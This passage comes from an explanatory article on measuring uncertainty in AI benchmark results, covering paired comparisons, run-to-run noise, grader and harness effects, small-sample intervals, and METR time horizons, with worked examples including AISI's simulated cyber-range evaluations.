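The result is only just significant at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.045. An exact version of the test, which calculates how often 100 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40, gives 0.057, which is not significant. I would not put much trust in either conclusion when it depends on which of two reasonable formulas the analyst picked.

 

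Pairing helps because models tend to find the same questions hard. Miller gives the paired standard error as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors and *r* is the correlation between their scores, question by question. Here *r* is 0.76. If A alone had been right on 160 questions and B alone on 140, the scores would still be 72% and 70%, but *r* would be 0.27 and the interval would run from −1.4 to +5.4. Two published scores therefore aren't enough to show whether a lead is significant, which is why Miller asks developers to publish paired differences and correlations too.

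The top two models' scores on ExpertCrowd-SWE are less correlated across tasks than those of A and B, with a correlation of 0.42. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. If their scores were treated as independent samples, the interval for the 3.6-point lead would be about −3.6 to +10.8. Vrdoljak and colleagues report a narrower paired interval, from −1.4 to +9.7, which still includes zero. Claude Opus 5.5 did better on 53 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 41.

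### How many questions a comparison needs

Miller's sample-size formula turns the minimum detectable change around to give the number of questions:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- n is the number of independent questions.
- δ is the true difference the evaluator wants to detect, written as a fraction (0.03 for 3 points).
- z_α is 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power.
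- ω² is the variance, across questions, of the gap between the two models' long-run average scores.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each model's luck, averaged over questions.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers each model gives to each question.

With δ = 0.03, ω² = 1/9 and no randomness in the models' answers, the formula gives 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. He derives the 1/9 from two models whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, but those assumptions give ω² = 1/12 and about 730 questions. His advice is still sensible, because most evaluations have some randomness in the answers, which increases the number of questions needed.

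For models A and B, the variance of the per-question score difference is about 0.1. Detecting a true 2-point lead with 80% power would take about 1,950 questions, so their 1,000-question test had only about an even chance of detecting one. Detecting a 3-point lead would take about 870 questions if both models answered the same ones. When two versions answer separate sets, each needs 3,700.

Having models answer each question several times helps more when comparing two models than when estimating a single score. Pairing already removes much of the variation between questions, so what remains is mostly randomness in the models' answers. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable change from 13.2 points to 7.5.

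### Running the same test again

Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each model five times on every task and calculated two intervals for each score. The *task-sampling interval* uses the spread of scores across tasks and accounts for the variation expected from a different choice of tasks. The *run-to-run interval* accounts only for the variation expected from rerunning the same tasks. To calculate it, they scored the whole benchmark separately for each run, divided the standard deviation of the five scores by √5, and multiplied by 1.96.

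The task-sampling intervals, which apply when scores are used to estimate performance on a wider population of tasks, were ± 3.3 to ± 5.5 points. The run-to-run intervals, which apply only to the exact tasks tested, were ± 0.4 to ± 1.9 points. The choice of interval affects the comparison between the two leading models. Combining their run-to-run intervals gives about ± 2.4 points for the difference between their scores, so Claude Opus 5.5 is probably better than GPT-6 Astra on these 100 tasks. It is unresolved whether it would be better on another 100.

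Five runs give only a rough estimate of run-to-run variation. Claude Fable 5.1 had the largest spread between runs of the same task, 16.9 points on average, but the narrowest run-to-run interval, ± 0.4. Vrdoljak and colleagues attribute the narrow interval to variability averaging out across tasks. But averaging over 100 tasks and five runs should only narrow the interval to about ± 1.5, so the remaining difference is probably due to chance.

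Many evaluators run each task once. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, using three models and two sets of agent software. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, and they warn that reported gains of 2 or 3 points may be noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a later study of coding agents, cites a power analysis on the same benchmark in which detecting a 2-point gain took about nine runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

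The standard error from a single run accounts for luck, since lucky and unlucky answers add to the spread of scores, but only if luck affects each question separately. A slow server, for example, could spoil many tasks in the same run. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent luck would predict, especially when the model acts as an agent. When they do, the usual confidence interval is too narrow.

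Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make runs identical. *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests web-development agents, has a version with a simulated user who steps in only after the first attempt has failed. First attempts should therefore have the same results with or without that user, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. If the switches were independent, two runs of the same model would differ by 2 percentage points or more about one time in 16.

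Rounding is one reason the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different machines. If two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer. Yuan et al. (2025) studied this effect across hardware, software and precision settings in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

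Noise of this size has little effect on rankings when models' scores are far apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested eight agents on making programs run faster, in three rounds. The leader scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, but the same agents came first, second and last each time. Only agents with similar scores swapped places.

### Prompt wording

An evaluator also has to choose how to word each question. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in eight well-known benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They added typos and stray spaces, padded the text with quotation marks or blank lines, inserted personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrased. In their checks, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six models with publicly downloadable weights.

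Romanou and colleagues found that typos and changes in spacing lowered scores everywhere. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst such change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. The worst padding lowered the smallest Llama model's score by 21.6 points. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The losses are worst cases, because the researchers used the most harmful alteration of each type. They also ran each condition only once, so some of the changes in rank may be ordinary run-to-run variation.

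Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that prompt wording hardly mattered on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Four versions of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Romanou and colleagues, however, attribute about half of the variance to wording for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial models.

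These results are less contradictory than they look because Messing reworded prompts without changing their content or answer format, while the largest losses in Brittlebench came from damaged or padded text. Brittlebench's paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and those of most of the open-weight models by less than 1, although GPT-5's fell by 5.7. The percentages from Romanou and colleagues also describe individual answers, while Messing's describe the average score. If a new wording turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, 100 answers change but the average stays the same.

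A sensible rewording probably changes the average score on a large benchmark by a point or two for most models. That is as large as A's lead over B, but the rewording affects the lead only if it changes the two models' scores by different amounts.

### The grader

When answers are too open-ended for an answer key, evaluators often have another language model judge them. Messing had three such judges rate 141 answers from four models on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. In this study and one on political ideology, standard errors that ignored choices such as which judge to use were 53 to 70% too small, so a proper interval would be two to three times as wide.

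When a single judge grades a model's answers, adding questions makes the usual confidence interval less likely to cover the average score across judges, because the interval narrows around that one judge's average score. Suppose a model scores around 70%, and equally reasonable judges would give it average scores that differ with a standard deviation of 2 points. A "95%" interval calculated from one judge's scores with the ordinary formula covers the average over all such judges about 93% of the time with 100 questions, 75% with 1,000 and 34% with 10,000. Messing found the same pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

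On the AILuminate benchmark, using three judges and three versions of the prompt would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding more prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. Neither change would correct errors that all three judges share.

ExpertCrowd-SWE avoids most of the problem by grading 90 of its 100 tasks entirely with automatic checks. Its scoring rules still affect the results. One set of rules caps or cancels the score of a run that breaks an essential requirement. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 would score 3.7 points higher and GPT-6 Astra 2.9 points higher. Each difference is about as large as the gap between the two models, but the gap would change by only 0.8 points.

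Another rule affected the two models more unequally. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and reran any run that hit the limit on steps or output, which happened to 27 runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and apparently to none by GPT-6 Astra. Counting those 27 runs as zeros would lower Claude Opus 5.5's simple average over runs by about 3.4 points, nearly its whole lead. Zero is the harshest possible treatment, but none of the paper's intervals reflect that the lead could depend on how these runs are handled.

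### The harness

The *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. It presents the task, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. The harness can affect a model's score far more than any of the other factors.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The score reflects how few actions a model needs compared with people, not the percentage of correct answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results in two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

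| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are 37 points apart. An interval around 62.7% would account for variation between games and between runs in the Standard harness. With unlimited games, the interval would shrink to zero width, but the 37-point gap would remain.

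OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

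The two figures suit different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, because every model gets the same interface. The Provider Adapter is better for finding out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, which matters more when the concern is a dangerous ability. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a serious mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so its lead there is 55 points instead of 92.

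### Ranks and many comparisons

Leaderboards turn scores into ranks, which hide how close the scores are. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes how to give each rank an interval. The analyst runs a paired test on every pair of models. A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse.

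On ExpertCrowd-SWE, this ranks Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 1–2, Claude Fable 5.1 at 3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 4. Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 scored 33.5%, 32.5% and 32.2%, and all three rank 5–7. The data don't support listing them as fifth, sixth and seventh on a leaderboard.

Testing every pair of models makes false positives more likely. If seven models were equally good, a 5% test on all 21 pairs would still find about one significant difference on average. With 15 models and 105 pairs, it would find about five. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's correction, which Neuhof and Benjamini use, gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer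 significant.

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections give different results for the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap is 6.5 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5, which corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.005. Bonferroni over 21 pairs raises that to about 0.1. Under Holm, 16 pairs probably have smaller p-values, so the multiplier is 5 and the gap stays significant. The gap between the top two models is not significant even before correction. Its p-value is 0.20, and Holm leaves it unchanged because it multiplies the largest p-value by 1.

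How much to correct for multiple comparisons depends on what the analyst set out to test. A p-value of 0.045 for A against B needs no correction if that was the only comparison planned, but it does if the analyst compared A with ten rivals and then picked out B. Reporting only the best of several reruns also inflates the result. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the best of ten runs will be about 2.3 points above the model's average.

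Even a corrected test can understate uncertainty by far if it treats related results as independent. Neuhof and Benjamini had results for 15 models on MMLU, covering 57 subjects, with 100 questions from each and 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 combinations as separate observations, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they used the average for each subject instead, to account for the uncertainty from the choice of subjects, the rank intervals overlapped and three models could each have ranked fourth. Using the average for each prompt version gave clear ranks again, so on this benchmark the choice of subjects matters more than the wording of the prompt.

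The choice of languages can matter just as much. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, tested four models on the same question-answering task in several languages. Scores varied between languages with a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points, while rerunning the model and resampling the questions together added only about 1 point. Two of the models, Clarus-7B and gemma2-9B, differed by about 9 points in both English and German, but in opposite directions. Ranking these two by their average score across languages is possible, but a different selection of languages could easily reverse the order.

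Some benchmark subjects are of little use for ranking models. Neuhof and Benjamini found almost no significant differences among the 15 models on MMLU's virology questions, whereas the clinical knowledge questions separated them into several groups. They suggest dropping uninformative subjects, but using one part of the data to choose subjects and another to rank the models. Otherwise, the analyst would tend to keep subjects where chance exaggerated the differences.

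With enough questions, models can get separate ranks for differences too small to matter, so Neuhof and Benjamini also test whether a difference exceeds a margin, such as 2 points, instead of zero. With a 2-point margin, A and B would tie, because the interval for A's lead, 0.04 to 3.96, includes values below 2.

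## Evaluations with few tasks or few runs

Many evaluations that matter for safety are too small for Miller's formulas, because good tasks are expensive to write and a single attempt can be expensive to run. Bowyer and colleagues cite a contract-reading benchmark whose 510 labelled documents cost about $2 million. When they wrote, FrontierMath had around 300 very hard mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

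### Where the usual formula breaks

If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, the usual standard error is √(0 × 1 / 10), which is zero, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this means the model can never succeed, and ten successes out of ten would likewise mean it can never fail. With one or two successes in ten, the interval has some width, but its lower end is below zero.

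These absurd intervals reflect a wider problem. The formula uses the estimate to calculate its error, so an unlucky set of attempts lowers both the estimate and the calculated error. If the model's true success rate is 5%, all ten attempts will fail about 60% of the time, and the interval will then miss the true rate. Overall, the "95%" interval contains the true rate only 40% of the time.

The bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the data, doesn't help. Resampling ten failures can only produce ten failures.

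### Three better intervals

Take a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. The usual formula gives 30% ± 28 points, or about 2% to 58%.

The *Wilson interval* tests every possible true rate using the standard error that rate would produce, and keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors from the observed score. With *p̂* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96,

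centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.3 + 0.192) / 1.384 = 0.356

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) = 1.416 × √(0.0210 + 0.0096) = 0.248.

The interval runs from 10.8% to 60.3%. Its centre is closer to 50% than the observed score is, which keeps both ends between 0 and 100%.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact probabilities for the number of successes instead of the bell curve. For three successes in ten, the 95% interval runs from 6.7% to 65.2%. If the true rate were 6.7%, three or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65.2%, three or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time.

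The third method gives a credible interval. With a flat prior, the probability of each true rate *p* after *s* successes in *n* attempts is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. This curve is the *Beta distribution* with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1, here Beta(4, 8). Removing 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves an interval of 10.9% to 61.0%. The Clopper–Pearson limits are also points on Beta distributions, with the lower limit at the 2.5% point of Beta(s, n − s + 1) and the upper limit at the 97.5% point of Beta(s + 1, n − s).

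| 95% interval (%) | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0 to 0 | 2 to 58 | 30 to 90 |
| Wilson | 0 to 28 | 11 to 60 | 31 to 83 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 31 | 7 to 65 | 26 to 88 |
| Beta, flat prior | 0 to 28 | 11 to 61 | 31 to 83 |

Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider because they guarantee at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. Wilson and Beta intervals come close to 95% on average but can fall below it at particular rates. With ten attempts and a true rate of 5%, they contain the true rate 91% of the time, compared with 99% for Clopper–Pearson. The extra width seems worth having when someone will rely on one end of the interval as a safety limit, but Wilson is fine for ordinary reporting.

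### What the simulations found

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on simulated evaluations, where the true success rate is known. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

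With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same design gives about 77% with ten questions and 50% with three. With three questions and evenly spread true rates, half of all datasets have all answers right or all wrong, so the interval has no width. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate too rarely. Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at every sample size, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

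This test favoured the Beta interval because its flat prior matched the distribution from which the simulation drew the true rates, so its average coverage had to be 95%. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test with true rates bunched around 17%, 50% or 83%. The flat-prior intervals then tended to be too wide, but the excess width shrank fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. Their coverage generally didn't fall below that of the usual formula, so the case against the usual formula doesn't depend on the first test's bias towards the Beta interval.

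They also simulated clustered questions, comparisons between two models, and a score that isn't a simple average. In all of these cases, the usual formula gave intervals that contained the true value too rarely when samples were small. For clustered questions, Miller's clustered standard error had the same problem, and only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. To compare two models on separate questions, they recommend drawing a few thousand values from each model's Beta distribution, subtracting one set from the other, and using the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. When both models answer the same questions, a more complicated version also estimates the correlation between them.

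Miller agrees with Bowyer and colleagues that evaluators should account for clusters and pair questions where they can, but they disagree about how to calculate the interval. Miller would calculate a standard error and multiply it by 1.96 to get the margin of error. Bowyer and colleagues would use Wilson or Bayesian intervals at every sample size, because they think these do no worse on large benchmarks and that nobody can say in advance how many questions make the normal approximation reliable. They deliberately avoid naming a cutoff. They would also treat each part of a large benchmark as a small evaluation of its own.

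In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also found evidence in simulations against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 items. But he found that the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues deteriorates beyond about 125 items, probably because Bowyer's code draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data. As the data accumulate, fewer candidates fit, and the interval comes to depend on a handful of them. More draws should fix this, but Miller's paired formula is simpler once there are several hundred questions.

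Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which seems too strict for a single success rate. A Clopper–Pearson interval is valid with ten attempts, and without an interval, readers may take "30%" as exact.

### A network attack in ten attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had finished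 it in 6 of 10 attempts.

The success rate doubled, but the sample is tiny. *Newcombe's interval* for a difference combines the two Wilson intervals. It takes the distance from each score to the relevant end of its own interval, and adds the distances as the square root of the sum of their squares. In percentage points,

lower end = 30 − √(28.7² + 30.3²) = −12

upper end = 30 + √(23.2² + 19.2²) = +60.

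The change is also unresolved under an exact test. The two versions together had 9 successes in 20 attempts. If they were equally good, those 9 successes would have fallen at random among the 20 attempts, and the newer version would have had 6 or more of them 18.5% of the time. A split at least this uneven in favour of the older version is just as probable, so the p-value is 0.37.

With flat priors, there is about a 90% chance that the newer checkpoint is better at this range, but the improvement could be almost any size up to 60 percentage points. With ten attempts per checkpoint, AISI would usually detect only a difference of about 59 points or more. AISI would have needed about 40 attempts per checkpoint, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

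In the same evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The interval for the difference between their success rates is ± 36 percentage points, so the tie is weak evidence that the two models are equally capable.

Counting steps uses more of the data than counting complete attacks. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. But ten attempts at 32 steps are not 320 independent observations, since a model that gets stuck early also misses every later step. Repeating the attack also gives information only about this network.

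If a model has finished the range even once, its true success rate is above zero, and no interval is needed to establish that. Someone could dispute this only by arguing that the success wasn't genuine, for example because the model had seen the solution or the range was faulty. AISI's April result, the first complete attack, therefore showed that the attack was possible, regardless of the uncertainty about the May increase.

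The exact success rate may not matter much for an attacker who can keep trying. At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success. Even at 6.7%, the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, the chance would be 50%. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attackers might get fewer tries.

### When every attempt fails

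A model that has failed every attempt may still succeed sometimes. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is the *rule of three*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

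| Failures in a row | Highest true rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

These limits put the 5% risk of error on one side, because when every attempt fails, only the upper limit needs estimating. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval puts 2.5% on that side, so its upper limit after 20 failures is 17%. The rule also gives a lower limit on the success rate when every attempt succeeds. A model that gets 15 out of 15 on AIME, a mathematics competition, could have a true success rate as low as 82%.

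A developer who writes "the model cannot do this" after 20 failures has shown only that it probably succeeds less than 14% of the time. At that rate, someone with ten tries would have a 78% chance of at least one success. A more defensible claim would give the number of attempts and the upper limit, and compare the limit with a rate fixed in advance as low enough. Which rate is low enough depends on the harm and on how often someone could try. (The same arithmetic applies to incidents that nobody has yet seen in deployed use, but there it's harder to count the opportunities.)

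The rule of three also assumes that later attempts will be like the ones tested. Repeating a test under the same conditions does not show how the results would change under different ones. In a set of narrower cyber tests by AISI, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

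AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't finish it. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was weak at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the office-network part of the range. A month later, the newer checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

The data don't show that the earlier version could have done it too, because the newer checkpoint may have gained the ability in between. They also don't show that it gained the ability, because even ten failures out of ten followed by three successes out of ten would give an exact p-value of 0.21. In practice, a failed test can become out of date within a month, even when the model's name stays the same.

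### Comparing a model with a few people

The detective benchmark in *Watson & Holmes* has another source of uncertainty, because it compares models with only five people, all computer science undergraduates at University College London. Its main result is that AI performance rose from the bottom quarter of this group to about the top 5% over nine months of 2025.

Five people are too few to locate the top 5% by counting, so the percentile depends on an assumption about how human scores are distributed. If a model beat all five, up to 45% of similar students might still beat it, by the rule of three's exact formula with *n* = 5. Assuming that students' scores follow a bell curve allows a sharper estimate, but five people give only a rough idea of the curve's centre and width. A model estimated to be at the top 5% could therefore be anywhere from about the top 40% to well inside the top 1%.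 The result would also apply only to students like these, who had volunteered to solve detective cases for pay.

The 37 questions are also not fully independent, because they come from 11 cases. The benchmark's standard error of 0.15 for the choice of questions treats them as if they were. If scores within a case had a correlation of 0.3, about the same as for the translated problems in MGSM, that standard error would be about 0.19. Combining it with the run-to-run error of 0.08 would give a total of 0.21 instead of 0.17.

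More runs would reduce only the smallest of these errors. For the claim about people, recruiting more participants would help most. The paper also reports that models did worse on longer cases, but the number of cases limits the evidence for this. With 11 cases, a correlation between length and average score would have to exceed about 0.6 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level.

### Sharing information between small evaluations

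Evaluators often have several small sets of results for the same model. Analysing each set separately leaves every interval very wide, while pooling them hides any differences. A *hierarchical model* is a compromise that treats the success rates on different tasks as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with the rates.

Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of attempts across many similar tasks, and the true success rates on individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. A Beta(4, 6) distribution describes that spread, and it has the same effect as ten earlier attempts with four successes. If the model then fails a new task five times out of five, the estimate for that task is (4 + 0)/(10 + 5), or 27%, with a 95% credible interval from 8% to 51%. After 50 failures in a row, the estimate would be 7%. This method is called *partial pooling*,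 and it moves a task's estimate further towards the average when the task has less data.

AISI developed methods and software for this kind of analysis. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe them as suitable for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The statistical model can have several levels, with repeated attempts grouped within questions, questions within subjects, and subjects within broader domains, and it estimates the variation at each level. It uses individual results, so evaluators don't have to average repeated attempts first and lose information about how much they varied. Luettgau and colleagues argue that estimating everything in one model also removes the need to correct for multiple comparisons.

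One proposal is for evaluators to use probabilities when a score is close to a safety threshold. If the threshold is 25%, for example, a score of 24.9% is hardly safer than 25.1%. With a flat prior, 3 successes in 10 attempts give a 71% chance that the true rate is above 25%, and 2 in 10 still give a 46% chance. But a flat prior puts that chance at 75% before the test is run, so the 3 successes slightly lowered it. With so few attempts, evaluators should always report the prior along with the probability.

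A prior can also come from other published results. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates the success rate as (2*m* + *s*)/(2 + *n*), where *s* is the number of successes in *n* attempts and *m* is the success rate expected from public data. This gives the public data the weight of two attempts. If *m* is 10%, then 3 successes in 10 attempts give an estimate of 27%, which is still close to the observed 30%. In the hierarchical example above, the prior had the weight of ten attempts, and whether that is reasonable depends on how similar the tasks are.

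Partial pooling can mislead because it assumes that the tasks are similar. The 27% estimate for a task the model has never solved makes sense if the task resembles the others, but it is too high if the task needs a skill the model lacks. Pooling can also make an estimate too low, which is more worrying. If a model is poor at most attacks but has succeeded at one of them in all five attempts, pooling lowers the estimate for the attack that matters. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous should report the raw count next to the pooled estimate.

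Hierarchical models also need enough groups to estimate how much the groups differ. With only two cyber ranges, the data contain almost no information about how success rates vary between networks, so the estimate would depend mostly on the prior.

Luettgau and colleagues treat two estimates as different when their credible intervals don't overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which applies Bayesian intervals to small mathematics benchmarks, also requires non-overlap to declare a difference. This rule misses real differences, as it does with confidence intervals. A Bayesian analysis can instead calculate the probability distribution of the difference directly.

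## Time horizons and other figures that come from a fitted model

A time horizon comes from a curve fitted to test results, whereas a benchmark score is an average of them. Most published horizons come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A horizon has the usual sampling error, and it also depends on the shape of the curve and the accuracy of the estimates of how long the tasks take people.

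### From attempts to a horizon

METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. The calculation has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours average to 2 hours. If nobody has finished the task, a researcher estimates its length.
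2. The AI model attempts every task, typically six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the model's chance *p* of completing a task of length *t*.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other parameter, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that maximise

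Σ w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)),

where the sum is over tasks, *S* is the share of attempts that passed and *w* is the task's weight. Apart from the weights, this picks the curve that makes the observed results most probable. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

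Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap with three levels. Each round draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each chosen task, recalculates the weights and fits the curve again. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

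The bootstrap redraws the tasks, so the interval applies to a wider population of similar tasks. Most of the interval's width comes from the choice of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts at the same tasks would therefore narrow the interval only a little.

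### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

In its January 2026 table, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 214 minutes (95% interval 117 to 480) and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320 minutes (170 to 729). The ratio is 1.5. Horizons vary by factors, so the interval for the ratio is easiest to calculate with natural logarithms:

standard error for GPT-5 = log(480/117) / 3.92 = 0.36

standard error for Claude Opus 4.5 = log(729/170) / 3.92 = 0.37

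standard error of the difference, if independent = √(0.36² + 0.37²) = 0.52.

The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.40, and 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.52 converts back to a ratio between about 0.5 and 4. On these figures, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could be anywhere from about half to about four times as long as GPT-5's, so the two horizons could be equal.

That interval is too wide because the two models attempted the same tasks, so part of their error cancels in the ratio, as it does in a paired comparison of benchmark scores. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 3.1. With a correlation of 0.8, it would run from about 0.95 to 2.4. The interval would exclude 1 only if the correlation exceeded about 0.84.

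Nobody can work out the correlation between two models' horizon estimates from the published intervals, because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. A paired bootstrap would draw the same task families and tasks for both models in each round, but draw each model's attempts separately. It would then fit both curves and record the ratio of the two horizons. The middle 95% of these ratios would be the interval for the ratio. This method needs the results of individual attempts, which METR publishes.

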